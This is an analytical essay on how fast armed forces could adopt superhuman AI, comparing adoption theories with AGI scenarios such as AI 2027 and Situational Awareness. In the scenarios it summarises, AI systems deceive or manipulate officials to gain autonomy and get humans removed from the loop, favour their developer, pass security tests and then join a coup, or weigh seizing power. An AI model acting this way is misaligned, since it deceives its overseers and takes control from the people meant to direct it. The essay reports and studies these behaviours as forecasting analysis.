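# Military adoption of superhuman AI in AGI scenario forecasts

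## What must change before an armed force can use a new kind of AI?

An AGI scenario forecast is a dated narrative of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and what follows, presented as a plausible or likely future. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are the best-known examples of these forecasts. In them, a company builds superhuman AI, which is better than the best humans at a stated range of tasks, or superintelligence, which is better at nearly every cognitive task. Within months or a few years, the military balance between states has changed.

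In such a scenario, the adoption lag is the time between the capability date, when a system able to do a task first exists in a laboratory, and the day an armed force can use that system at scale in operations. Some military technologies have had very long adoption lags. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but then valued it mainly for launching aircraft to spot for battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, adds that understanding the idea was still not enough. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and the Chinese navy, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent at it in 2018.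 Similarly, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together.

### Access, fielding and integration

The lag has three stages. *Access* means that the system is available on military networks. *Fielding* means that units have it. *Integration* means that the force has changed its doctrine, training and command to use it. Doctrine is the official account of how a force fights, and the force bases its training and organisation on it.

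A hypothetical case shows what each stage involves. In January, a laboratory finishes a planning AI that writes better operational plans than any human staff officer. The US Army wants to use it in a corps headquarters, which plans the movement, fire and supply of tens of thousands of soldiers in several divisions.

Before service members can log in, security officials have to grant an authority to operate, the approval that software needs before it runs on a US government network. They will want to know where the model stores what it reads, who can access it and whether an enemy could tamper with it. If the plans are secret, the company must also install the model on machines cut off from the open internet. Existing funds can perhaps cover a small trial, but licences for every headquarters probably have to wait for a new budget. Once all this is done, some officers have accounts and a newspaper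 can accurately report that the Army has the AI, but the corps still plans as it did in December.

Before an armed force can use a planning AI, engineers must connect it to data systems with different owners, formats and levels of secrecy. Without that data, even a capable AI will write plans that don't account for where the fuel is, which bridges will bear a tank or how much ammunition a brigade has left. The AI must then be tested. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American law requires field tests of weapons, equipment and munitions under realistic combat conditions. A planning AI is hard to test because a campaign has no known correct answer. Testers have to compare its plans with human ones in war games, against an opponent who adapts and feeds it false reports.

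Integration is the least visible part. An AI might produce in ten minutes a plan that used to take a corps's staff two days. But if the commander still holds the same briefings, and the divisions still need the same hours to turn the plan into their own orders, the corps will fight as it did before. To gain from the speed, it must shorten its whole planning cycle, teach staff officers to check a plan they did not write, decide who is responsible for a bad one, and put all of this into doctrine so that the neighbouring corps works the same way.

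If the stages follow strictly one after another, the lag is simply their sum:

L = A + F + I

where A, F and I are the times for access, fielding and integration. With made-up figures of 4, 10 and 16 months, L is 30 months. A reform that cut access from four months to one week would still leave a lag of more than 26. In practice the stages overlap, since doctrine writers can start work on a prototype, and the lag is then the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Speeding up a step outside that chain gains nothing.

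The total lag also depends on how new the system is. The full lag applies to the first system of a new kind, but a corps that has already reorganised around one planning AI can adopt a better model from the same laboratory without relearning how to work, which removes most of I.

### Horowitz: money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, devised adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly among states and others slowly or hardly at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that an adopter needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can make the necessary changes in recruiting, training or operations. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

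The financial burden depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and a civilian market for the technology reduces it. Organisational capacity is harder to observe. Horowitz looks at how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, counting from the last change of regime or major lost war. A critical *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies describes his four cases, which differ in how much money and reorganisation they require. Carriers require a great deal of both. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, suicide terrorism is cheap but requires a lot, and battleships fall in the middle on both counts.

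Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, which covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task. He expects software to spread faster than hardware in general. An MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone with a remote pilot, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it. Training the algorithm may take a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less. Software also spreads easily when the organisation doesn't have to change to use it. His example is Project Maven, then a new Pentagon effort to automate the analysis of drone video, which threatened no high-status occupation and did not alter how any service operated.

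Horowitz expects much more trouble where the best use of AI would require a military to change how it is equipped and organized. Swarms of cheap drones would compete with small numbers of expensive crewed aircraft and threaten the careers of the people who fly them. Even a semi-autonomous battle-management system would probably need new specialities and new rules for promotion. Horowitz blames this kind of bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself.

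The hypothetical planning AI could fall on either side of this line, depending on how an armed force uses it. If the existing staff use it as a drafting aid, it resembles Maven, and the theory implies quick adoption. If the force uses it to halve the staff and move decisions to another level of command, it resembles the swarm, and the theory implies slower adoption. The code is the same in both cases, so readers can't infer the speed of adoption from a forecast that gives only the date the software becomes available.

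One weakness of the theory is that it ranks innovations by difficulty without estimating how many months any of them would take to adopt. *Book Review* also complains that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capacity, which invites the circular reasoning that a force had the capacity because it succeeded. It further objects that the theory leaves out demand. North Korea, one of the world's poorest economies, built nuclear weapons because it badly wanted them. Horowitz replies that strong motives may explain who tries but not who succeeds. The dispute matters for any scenario in which two great powers race each other, because their motive to adopt is about as strong as it can be.

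### Ding: spreading a technology across a whole force

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, draws on economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale. According to the Elliott School's summary, he credits institutions that spread an advance through the whole economy, and gives less weight to being first. Chang Che, drawing on Ding's book, writes in the *New Yorker* that steel, electricity, chemicals and cars are commonly credited with making the United States the leading economy, but that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations.

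Ding and Allan Dafoe's 2021 article on AI and the military, *Engines of Power*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Such a technology keeps improving and has many uses, but most of its benefit depends on other things changing around it. Factories are the standard example. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when plants gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout to suit, so the dynamo, available in the 1870s, did not transform manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

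Armed forces took years to make full use of radio. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet first carried wireless telegraphs in 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a global but patchy network. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board, because a captain out of contact with the shore had been in full command of his ship. Officers would have the same objection to a planning AI that lets a distant headquarters write a division's orders.

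Ding and Dafoe contrast this with the submarine, a narrower technology that they say had its effect after a relatively short delay. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. But by their dates, that took thirteen years, compared with fourteen for radio in the Royal Navy, counting both from when the first navy took delivery. The contrast is more convincing for electricity as a whole, because radar arrived only in the 1940s, than for any single use of it. Some uses spread fast, such as searchlights, which other countries soon copied after French defenders turned them on the Prussians besieging Paris.

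Under Ding and Dafoe's argument, a particular piece of AI software can arrive early, but the deepest effects on military power arrive late because they come from many applications accumulating across a force. They suggest that these effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. That date rests on an analogy with a single case, and they acknowledge that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously and that there is some evidence societies now absorb general-purpose technologies faster than they used to. Their claim that a technology's surroundings have to change before it brings large benefits deserves more weight than the date.

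The two approaches disagree about who benefits. Horowitz thinks commercial AI may spread quickly between countries and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, although he also sketches a world in which the leaders extend their lead. Ding and Dafoe expect an advantage for forces that can draw on a broad civilian base of skills and industry. In 1914 Russia had submarines as good as the best foreign ones, but one of its two main armies at Tannenberg had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans had access to its marching orders.

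### Four ways to treat the lag

In both theories, people adopt the technology. Superhuman AI might do part of that work itself, by writing the code that connects the databases or drafting the new manuals, and it might take over the commander's job altogether. Long lags in the past therefore do not settle whether a scenario is wrong. Scenarios can instead be compared by whether they model the lag, shorten it, ignore it, or bypass it by delegation, which means giving an AI the authority to decide or act in operations without a human approving each action.

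Suppose a scenario has the planning AI finished in January and an army winning a campaign with it in June. The lag is *modelled* if the scenario lists the steps between the two months, gives their durations and justifies them. A modelled lag may be short, so long as a reader can check it against real cases. The lag is *shortened* if the scenario acknowledges the steps but gives a reason they take less time than usual, such as emergency powers or AI engineers who work around the clock. That reason may apply only to some steps. For example, a division still needs weeks in the field to rehearse a new way of moving, even if software can connect two databases overnight.

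A scenario *ignores* the lag if it includes nothing between January and June. It *bypasses* the lag if the AI itself plans the campaign and issues the orders, so the staff never has to learn a new way of planning. Delegating command to the AI removes much of the integration stage, but the force still needs network approval, data connections, and weapons and units that can carry out the AI's orders. Someone with the authority to command must also decide to hand it over.

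One scenario can fit several labels. It may bypass the lag in cyber operations, where the AI needs little beyond computers and access, but shorten it for drones that factories still have to build and ignore it for the fleet. Readers can't judge from the labels whether a date is right. A scenario that ignores the lag may still give the correct month, but readers can't tell why.

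## How does AI 2027 get superhuman AI into the armed forces?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models design better models until one of them is superintelligent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against its makers. The committee keeps using the model in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending it shuts the model down and OpenBrain rebuilds from an older, more transparent design.

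In AI 2027, the Pentagon adopts AI slowly at first. Procurement delays its use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, and the newest models are still not in its command networks in August 2027. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By about the middle of 2028, senior officers have agreed to take humans out of the loop and delegate operations to AI. By 2029, the United States and China both have large stocks of new weapons.

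The table lists the steps leading to the race ending and how AI 2027 treats the delay at each one. "Partly modelled" marks a step where AI 2027 describes a delay but not its length.

| Date in the story | Step towards military use | Treatment of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense (DOD) buys more from OpenBrain; bureaucracy and procurement slow integration | Partly modelled |
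| February 2027 | OpenBrain briefs the DOD on Agent-2, whose hacking skills impress officials most | Ignored: no steps between briefing and use |
| May 2027 | The DOD contract gives OpenBrain's staff two months to get security clearances | Shortened: officials expedite them |
| August 2027 | The President asks if AI is safe in command networks; only older models are on trial, in other roles | Partly modelled |
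| November 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, including in defence research and cyberattacks | Bypassed |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent; military leaders can talk to it directly | Ignored: no approval or installation time |
| About mid-2028 | Senior officers accept humans out of the loop and speed up deployment | Bypassed |
| Rest of 2028 | AI directs new factories, some of which make weapons | Shortened: AI management and waived rules |
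| 2029 | Both countries have new drones, missiles and interceptors | Shortened for production, ignored for testing |

### Late 2026 to October 2027

In AI 2027, the DOD starts buying more from OpenBrain directly in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process." In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the contract as an other transaction (OT) agreement, which falls outside the normal procurement rules, with a DX rating, the highest priority a US defence order can carry. They are "not at all confident" that the collaboration would be funded this way, and chose a specific arrangement to keep the story concrete.

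It is a little odd that the procurement process still slows adoption, since OT agreements exist to get around most of it. Bureaucracy is a more believable cause of delay. A DX rating moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue, but it does not connect a model to an army's databases or get it permission to run on a secret network. The authors consider their forecast through 2026, which includes this entry, much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends.

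In January 2027 only fifty government officials know what the next model, Agent-2, can really do, and ten of them work at the DOD. In February OpenBrain briefs the department, the National Security Council and the US AI Safety Institute. One copy of Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the DOD regards that as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

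AI 2027 doesn't describe how the armed forces would get Agent-2 or use it. When China steals the model soon after the briefing, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has cut its main datacentre off from outside networks. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether Agent-2 carried them out, or under whose command. It does describe military and intelligence personnel joining OpenBrain's security team. In May, the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the paperwork, and most employees get their clearances in time.

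By August AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research. The President wonders whether it is safe to integrate these systems into military command-and-control (C2) networks, through which commanders direct their forces. AI 2027 adds in another footnote that this has not happened yet with the latest models. The armed forces have tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance, and have plans for more. OpenBrain finished training Agent-1 in late 2025, so if Agent-1 is among those older models, it took up to twenty months to reach military trials.

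In October the government amends the 2026 contract to set up the Oversight Committee, through which officials and company leaders manage OpenBrain together. Presumably the same contract can cover every later model.

### From superintelligence to new weapons

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 could, among other things, help with defence research and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. OpenBrain gives it more autonomy in all these areas, so the first delegation in the story comes from the company.

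In December, Agent-5 is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and military leaders can talk to it directly. Separate clusters of copies handle classified work on especially secure machines. AI 2027 doesn't show anyone spending time building those clusters or approving them for secret data. The closest it comes to an explanation is Agent-5's offer, a month earlier, to lobby the government and help OpenBrain get through the bureaucracy.

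In the scenario's entry for mid-2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises an arsenal that can resist them "within a few months". Senior officers put aside their discomfort about removing humans from the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry. By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and new nuclear missiles and interceptors.

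Counted from December 2027, the implied lags are:

- less than a month until military leaders have access;
- about 6 months until senior officers accept humans out of the loop;
- 13 to 21 months until the new weapons exist in quantity.

The last range runs from January to September 2029, because the two countries agree to end their buildup before the story reaches "late 2029". The weapons take 7 to 15 months from the officers' decision in mid-2028, so Agent-5 may deliver rather later than it promised. Adopting Agent-5 itself also takes at least six months, since the officers are still speeding up its deployment in mid-2028 and the entry gives no completion date.

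Even so, the pace changes abruptly. Agent-1 may have needed twenty months to reach trials in data analysis, while Agent-5 goes from the laboratory to operations without human approval in six or seven. AI 2027 can move this fast because the existing armed forces hardly have to go through the organisational change that Horowitz sees as the obstacle. In a passage on military coups, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe armies of drones and robots that the AIs in OpenBrain's datacentres design and pilot. Once such an army is stronger than the human one, whoever controls the AIs holds power.

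A second army of this kind still needs equipment, and in AI 2027 getting it takes time. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup, but it holds back partly because humans still lead in physical capabilities and control the nuclear weapons.

The United States and China do not go to war in either ending of AI 2027, so the new weapons are never used against an enemy that adapts to them. The 2029 date refers only to when the weapons exist. Armed forces normally run months or years of tests to try to find out whether such weapons would work as intended against each other.

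### Why the delay disappears

Fear of China is the motive throughout, but it sets in long before the lag in military adoption shrinks. By August 2027, China has stolen Agent-2 and the mood among informed officials is as grim as at the worst of the Cold War, yet the latest models are still outside the command-and-control (C2) networks. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, supports the general idea that rivalry speeds up adoption. It contrasts armed forces, which strategic competition rewards for integrating AI early and under uncertainty, with hospitals, where cautious practitioners obstruct mature tools. This is a good reason to expect armed forces to try harder than hospitals to adopt AI, but it isn't enough to estimate how many months they would save.

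Agent-5 becoming the government's adviser is the larger change between August 2027 and mid-2028. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day, and officials who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. When the government decides on human control, Agent-5 both describes the Chinese threat and proposes the response. In a footnote on possible weapons and military uses, Kokotajlo and colleagues mention the evidence for trusting it with command, which is that it beats every other strategist in wargames and simulations.

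AI 2027 plays down how much this depends on persuasion. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible for winning contracts, which lobbyists do all the time. Getting senior officers to give up human approval of operations within half a year is a much bigger request, and an ordinary lobbyist would probably fail. If the officers refused, or asked for a year of field trials first, the mid-2028 date would slip even if the superintelligence were already available.

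Both countries also set up special economic zones for AI-run production, where the government waives the usual rules and Agent-5 directs factory construction in detail. AI 2027 models the conversion on the Second World War, when American car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft, but assumes it happens about five times as fast. It calls this speed a reasonable guess but a very uncertain one.

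Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a more readable style, explains the comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander argues that if wartime bureaucrats could do that in three years, superintelligence might do it in one. He adds that he is sceptical but has only vague objections, while his co-authors have researched the question.

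Reaching full output in one year instead of three is a threefold speed-up, compared with fivefold in the footnotes. With a start in mid-2028, five times the speed of Willow Run gives full output in about January 2029 and three times gives it in mid-2029, both of which fit the story. But Willow Run made a bomber that had already flown, so the comparison is little help in estimating how long it takes to test a new weapon or learn how to fight with it.

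AI 2027 does leave one regulator in place. In the same mid-2028 entry in which the officers give way, new medicines are moving through the US Food and Drug Administration at a speed that Kokotajlo and colleagues call unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow". Nothing comparable delays the weapons, although American law requires realistic field tests for weapons too. Governments in an arms race might waive tests for weapons and keep them for drugs. That would be a real argument for a short lag, but AI 2027 doesn't make it.

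### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces its suspect model with Safer-1, which is weaker but reasons in English that people can read. Superintelligence then arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

The new weapons arrive sooner anyway. In February the President chooses to race China, and OpenBrain begins converting car factories to make robots. By May the factories in the special zones are running, and the Pentagon gets first priority. Most of the robots are for factories and construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. May is one month after superintelligence, or three months after Safer-3, which is already better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task in February.

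Part of the difference comes from how AI 2027 narrates its two endings. The race ending covers all of 2028 in one entry, so weapons that appeared that autumn would only show up under 2029. The slowdown ending goes month by month. It also makes a more modest claim about May 2028, when the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

The two endings also differ on when robot production reaches a million a month. In the race ending this happens at the end of 2028, while in the slowdown ending it is projected for the middle of that year, even though superintelligence arrives later. The lag from superintelligence to new weapons ranges from one to 21 months, depending on the ending. That range is so wide that it is hard to treat either figure as a considered estimate of military adoption.

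The slowdown ending is vaguer about delegation and has no scene in which senior officers accept humans out of the loop. The arms race pushes both sides to place more trust in their AIs, and by June China's model is part of its military too. The ending is more explicit about cyber operations. In February 2028 the United States can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan and carry out attacks on China's main AI datacentre zone. The attacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40%, including the time China loses to strengthening its defences. The entry doesn't name the military command or agency in charge of the attacks, and the United States uses the agents as soon as it has them.

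Fear, advice and AI-run factories drive this ending as well. The President makes his choice after Safer-3 sets out the options, one of which is to do nothing and let China win. The American AI is honest here, so the speed of the buildup does not depend on an AI deceiving the Pentagon. A treaty in July leads to the end of the buildup, which has slowed by September. As in the race ending, the lag is bypassed for cyber and shortened for production, but peace comes before the armed forces have absorbed much of what the factories make.

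### What the authors have said since

Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in relations between states, because models are improving quickly at coding and an attacker needs no laboratory or explosives. He predicts that governments will face intense pressure to step in once AI masters hacking.

He also explains why the scenario contains so little gradual adoption. AI 2027 predicts that AI will improve mainly inside the datacentre, where slow factories and regulations can't hold it back, and then explores what happens when a finished superintelligence enters an otherwise unchanged world. Armed forces don't waste time adopting models that are soon obsolete, but they also miss the practice that adopting them would have given. When Agent-5 arrives, the Pentagon has only run trials of older models.

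*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, replies to critics who expect AI to have slow effects. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. The reply is about AI in general, and in an armed force, more capable AI would shorten approvals and field exercises only if it also made people more willing to skip steps.

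The team has since written a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026) describe as what the team thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The date is later because of the treaty, not because of a new estimate of how slowly the Pentagon works.

In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published AI 2027, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. If superintelligence comes two years later than in the scenario and the lags stay the same, officers accept humans out of the loop in mid-2030 and the new weapons appear in 2031. The lags might change, though, because the armed forces would have had two more years to practise with weaker models.

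## Do other AGI scenarios allow time for military adoption?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a looser timetable than *AI 2027*, with military effects a few years later. He thinks AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which is roughly what he means by AGI. In his scenario, the US government starts a national AGI project, which he calls The Project, in 2027 or 2028. AI automates AI research in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. He writes that by the early 2030s the entire US arsenal "will probably be obsolete".

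Aschenbrenner and the race ending of *AI 2027* date different military events. Aschenbrenner forecasts when existing arsenals become obsolete, which is one to three years after superintelligence if "early 2030s" means 2031 to 2033. *AI 2027* forecasts large stocks of new weapons 13 to 21 months after superintelligence. These intervals are fairly close, but an arsenal becomes obsolete as soon as a rival has much better weapons, when its owner may still be years away from replacing it. On the timing of replacement, Aschenbrenner says only that US forces will need reshaping "within a matter of years".

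### Who fields the weapons in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner leaves military adoption to whoever runs The Project. He mentions it in one clause of a long list of duties that also includes building AGI, keeping out Chinese spies and putting the economy on a wartime footing. He imagines the AI companies working with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud providers. Congress would probably have to approve the trillions of dollars in spending. These arrangements concern how the AI gets built. The two chapters that deal with military power, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project", don't describe how a weapon would get from the laboratory to a unit that has trained with it.

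He does think robotics could cause a delay of a few years. Engineers would have to solve the remaining machine-learning problems and test robots in the physical world, which is slower than testing in simulation. They would also have to build the first robots by ordinary means before robots could build their own factories. He argues that vast numbers of AI researchers will get through these steps quickly. His list covers development and production but leaves out the time a battalion needs to learn to fight alongside the robots.

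His own description of the 2030s makes that omission more serious. He compares the decade to living through twentieth-century military technology in less than ten years. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons, with each step taking a couple of years. Armed forces would have to re-equip and retrain about every two years. If integration takes longer than that, they will still be learning to use one generation of weapons when the next arrives. They could instead skip generations or leave the fighting to AI.

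Aschenbrenner seems to expect events to force people to trust superintelligent AI, so that it runs the American military as well as the economy by the end of the transition. He also suggests that the first superintelligences could give a decisive advantage before anyone deploys them widely, for instance by hacking older militaries to disable them. Either route would avoid the lag in military adoption. His Gulf War comparison and his claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents are assumptions about how much advantage a lead would give, so they don't help establish when that lead would occur.

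Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", citing the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. A US committee ignored a British report of March 1941 that concluded a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only that December. In his account, nearly all the delay comes before the government commits. His example of what happens next is the Covid response of 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. That example shows only that a legislature can appropriate money quickly in an emergency, and an armed force needs other things as well.

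The political changes the essay predicted have so far lagged behind the technical ones. Dubach's May 2026 review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the essay's claims about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track. But the leading laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of these deadlines run to 2028 or later.

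### Five scenarios with five speeds

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios for the same few years. The armed forces adopt AI at a different speed in each.

In two of the five scenarios, the military hardly changes. AI progress slows in *The Plateau*, and by late 2026 defence analysts no longer expect a decisive edge from AI. In *Big AI*, American companies sell very capable agents to the whole economy, but the United States and China both recognise how hard it would be for their governments to adopt them. China invests heavily but stops short of an all-out arms race, perhaps partly because adoption is slow.

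*Diplomacy* has the most recognisable portrayal of the Pentagon. Both governments want offensive military AI in 2026, but bureaucracy hinders them, and their defence departments don't know what the AI companies have built. The US tests a system for logistics and targeting support, and an internal audit finds that it keeps recommending strategies that favour its developer, even when they conflict with national interests. Military testing is meant to catch such faults, but few scenarios include a test that goes badly. Özcan and colleagues don't say how long the trial took or what it would have cost to fix the system.

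In *Arms Race*, the government overcomes the same bureaucracy. In mid-2026 the leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President responds by starting a secret project in which three companies and the government develop AI for intelligence and military use, in government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. The data centres are nearly finished in 2027 and run at full capacity from late that year. Getting the AI onto secure machines therefore takes over a year, which is a delay at the access stage, although intelligence agencies have been using commercial models since 2025.

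The later stages go much faster. In the months before July 2028, American commanders are still approving AI-written plans in wargames. In the *Hot War* ending, China invades Taiwan in August, and by then both sides have largely automated their command structures. Retaliatory strikes launch within seconds, with minimal human oversight. Thousands of American drones emerge from hidden warehouses, with no explanation of who ordered them, how long the factories took or which units practised with them.

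All this happens before superhuman AI exists, as the United States is projected in the story to reach it shortly before 2029. *Hot War* therefore has a shorter adoption lag than *AI 2027* and starts from weaker systems. In the other ending, which begins from the same events, China blockades Taiwan instead. The two countries agree to pause some military AI programmes, and automated command is not mentioned. The automation may therefore have been included because the war story needs it.

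The main difference between *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race* is that officials in the first don't know what the companies have, while the President in the second knows and makes it the first priority. The President's attention could plausibly speed up computer purchases and access to models, but it explains less about how commanders come to trust a machine with retaliation.

*Take-off* is the closest of the five to *AI 2027*. In 2028 the US President offers FrontierAI, the leading company, government contracts and fewer legal obstacles to adoption if it releases its best model. A Chinese company releases superintelligent agents in January 2029. By the end of that year, about eleven months later, both countries have factories that can make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, along with other robots for military and civilian use. The story explains that robots had only needed better software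 to work well, but it doesn't explain how the factories were built so quickly.

### Military and RAND writers

Zweibelson, who works with armed forces, doesn't dwell on the lag in military adoption in the 2030 episode of *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press. American AGI systems achieve nearly a century of progress in fields such as cancer treatment and spacecraft propulsion, and also produce a defence that makes incoming hypersonic missiles harmless. The story introduces this defence in the same sentence as the medical progress, though a real one would probably need sensors and interceptors across a continent, plus tests against live missiles.

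RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the Pentagon, has mostly avoided scenarios with specific dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave senators a hypothetical in which a company announces a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans, and the government has to decide what to do. The first of his five problems is wonder weapons, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI might give the first mover an advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".

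Jim Mitre's testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd, in which they argue that breakthroughs, with the exception of nuclear weapons, have rarely changed the military balance at once. They write that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than being the first to invent it, which is close to Horowitz's view. They therefore treat a weapon that suddenly shifts the balance as a risk worth planning for, but not as the expected outcome.

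RAND also runs crisis exercises about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an emergency. Each exercise combines an acute crisis with a signpost on the way to an AI-transformed future. The format is good for finding out what officials would want to know during a crisis, but it isn't designed to show how long an army would take to carry out their decisions.

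*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, largely assumes that militaries will adopt advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI would no longer need human supporters to seize power. In one of their examples, a military robot passes its security tests and joins a coup after deployment. Slow adoption would postpone that danger but not remove it, so their argument doesn't depend on when adoption happens.

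The table covers the works with a dated sequence of events.

| Scenario | Capability date | Date of military effect | Procurement mentioned? | Training or doctrine mentioned? | Who operates the system | Treatment of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI 2027; superintelligence 2030 | Early 2030s | For building AGI, not for buying weapons | Robot tests only | The Project, later AI itself | Shortened for robots; bypassed for hacking and command |
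| Özcan and colleagues: *The Plateau* | No AGI by 2029 | No decisive effect | Only security reviews in business | Only staff training in business | Not stated | Partly modelled, for business only |
| *Big AI* | Highly capable agents by 2027 | No decisive effect | Obstacles to government adoption | No | Not stated | Partly modelled |
| *Diplomacy* | Superhuman coders by 2029 | No decisive effect | Bureaucratic hurdles | One audited trial | Humans, with AI support | Partly modelled |
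| *Arms Race* (*Hot War* ending) | Hacking breakthrough mid-2026; superhuman AI expected before 2029 | August 2028 | Joint project and secure data centres | Wargames and practice dogfights | AI, with minimal oversight | Partly modelled for access; ignored for drones; bypassed for command |
| *Take-off* | Superintelligence January 2029 | Robot factories by end of 2029 | Contracts and fewer legal obstacles | No | AI, with humans approving | Shortened |
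| Zweibelson | AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Not in the 2030 episode | Not in the 2030 episode | Not stated | Ignored |

None of the seven scenarios accounts for the whole delay in military adoption. The obstacles are clearest in scenarios where AI never becomes decisive, while those with large military effects leave out training or replace it with a few rehearsals. The scenarios mention procurement more often than doctrine, perhaps because procurement is a familiar complaint about the Pentagon and a President can plausibly order an exception to its rules.

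### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, even if the methods keep improving quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals, for example, will change faster.

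The limit is strictest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals had bought. It looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Developers find such faults through use, but nobody can safely use an untested system at scale, so developers learn slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the slow electrification of factories, as Ding and Dafoe do.

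Scenario writers give several reasons why military adoption could be fast. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI to make today's limits irrelevant. In *Take-off*, agents need no physical installation or retraining because they use the same software as the people they work with. Aschenbrenner argues that competition might force governments to remove man-made barriers to military production, even if similar barriers remain in law and medicine.

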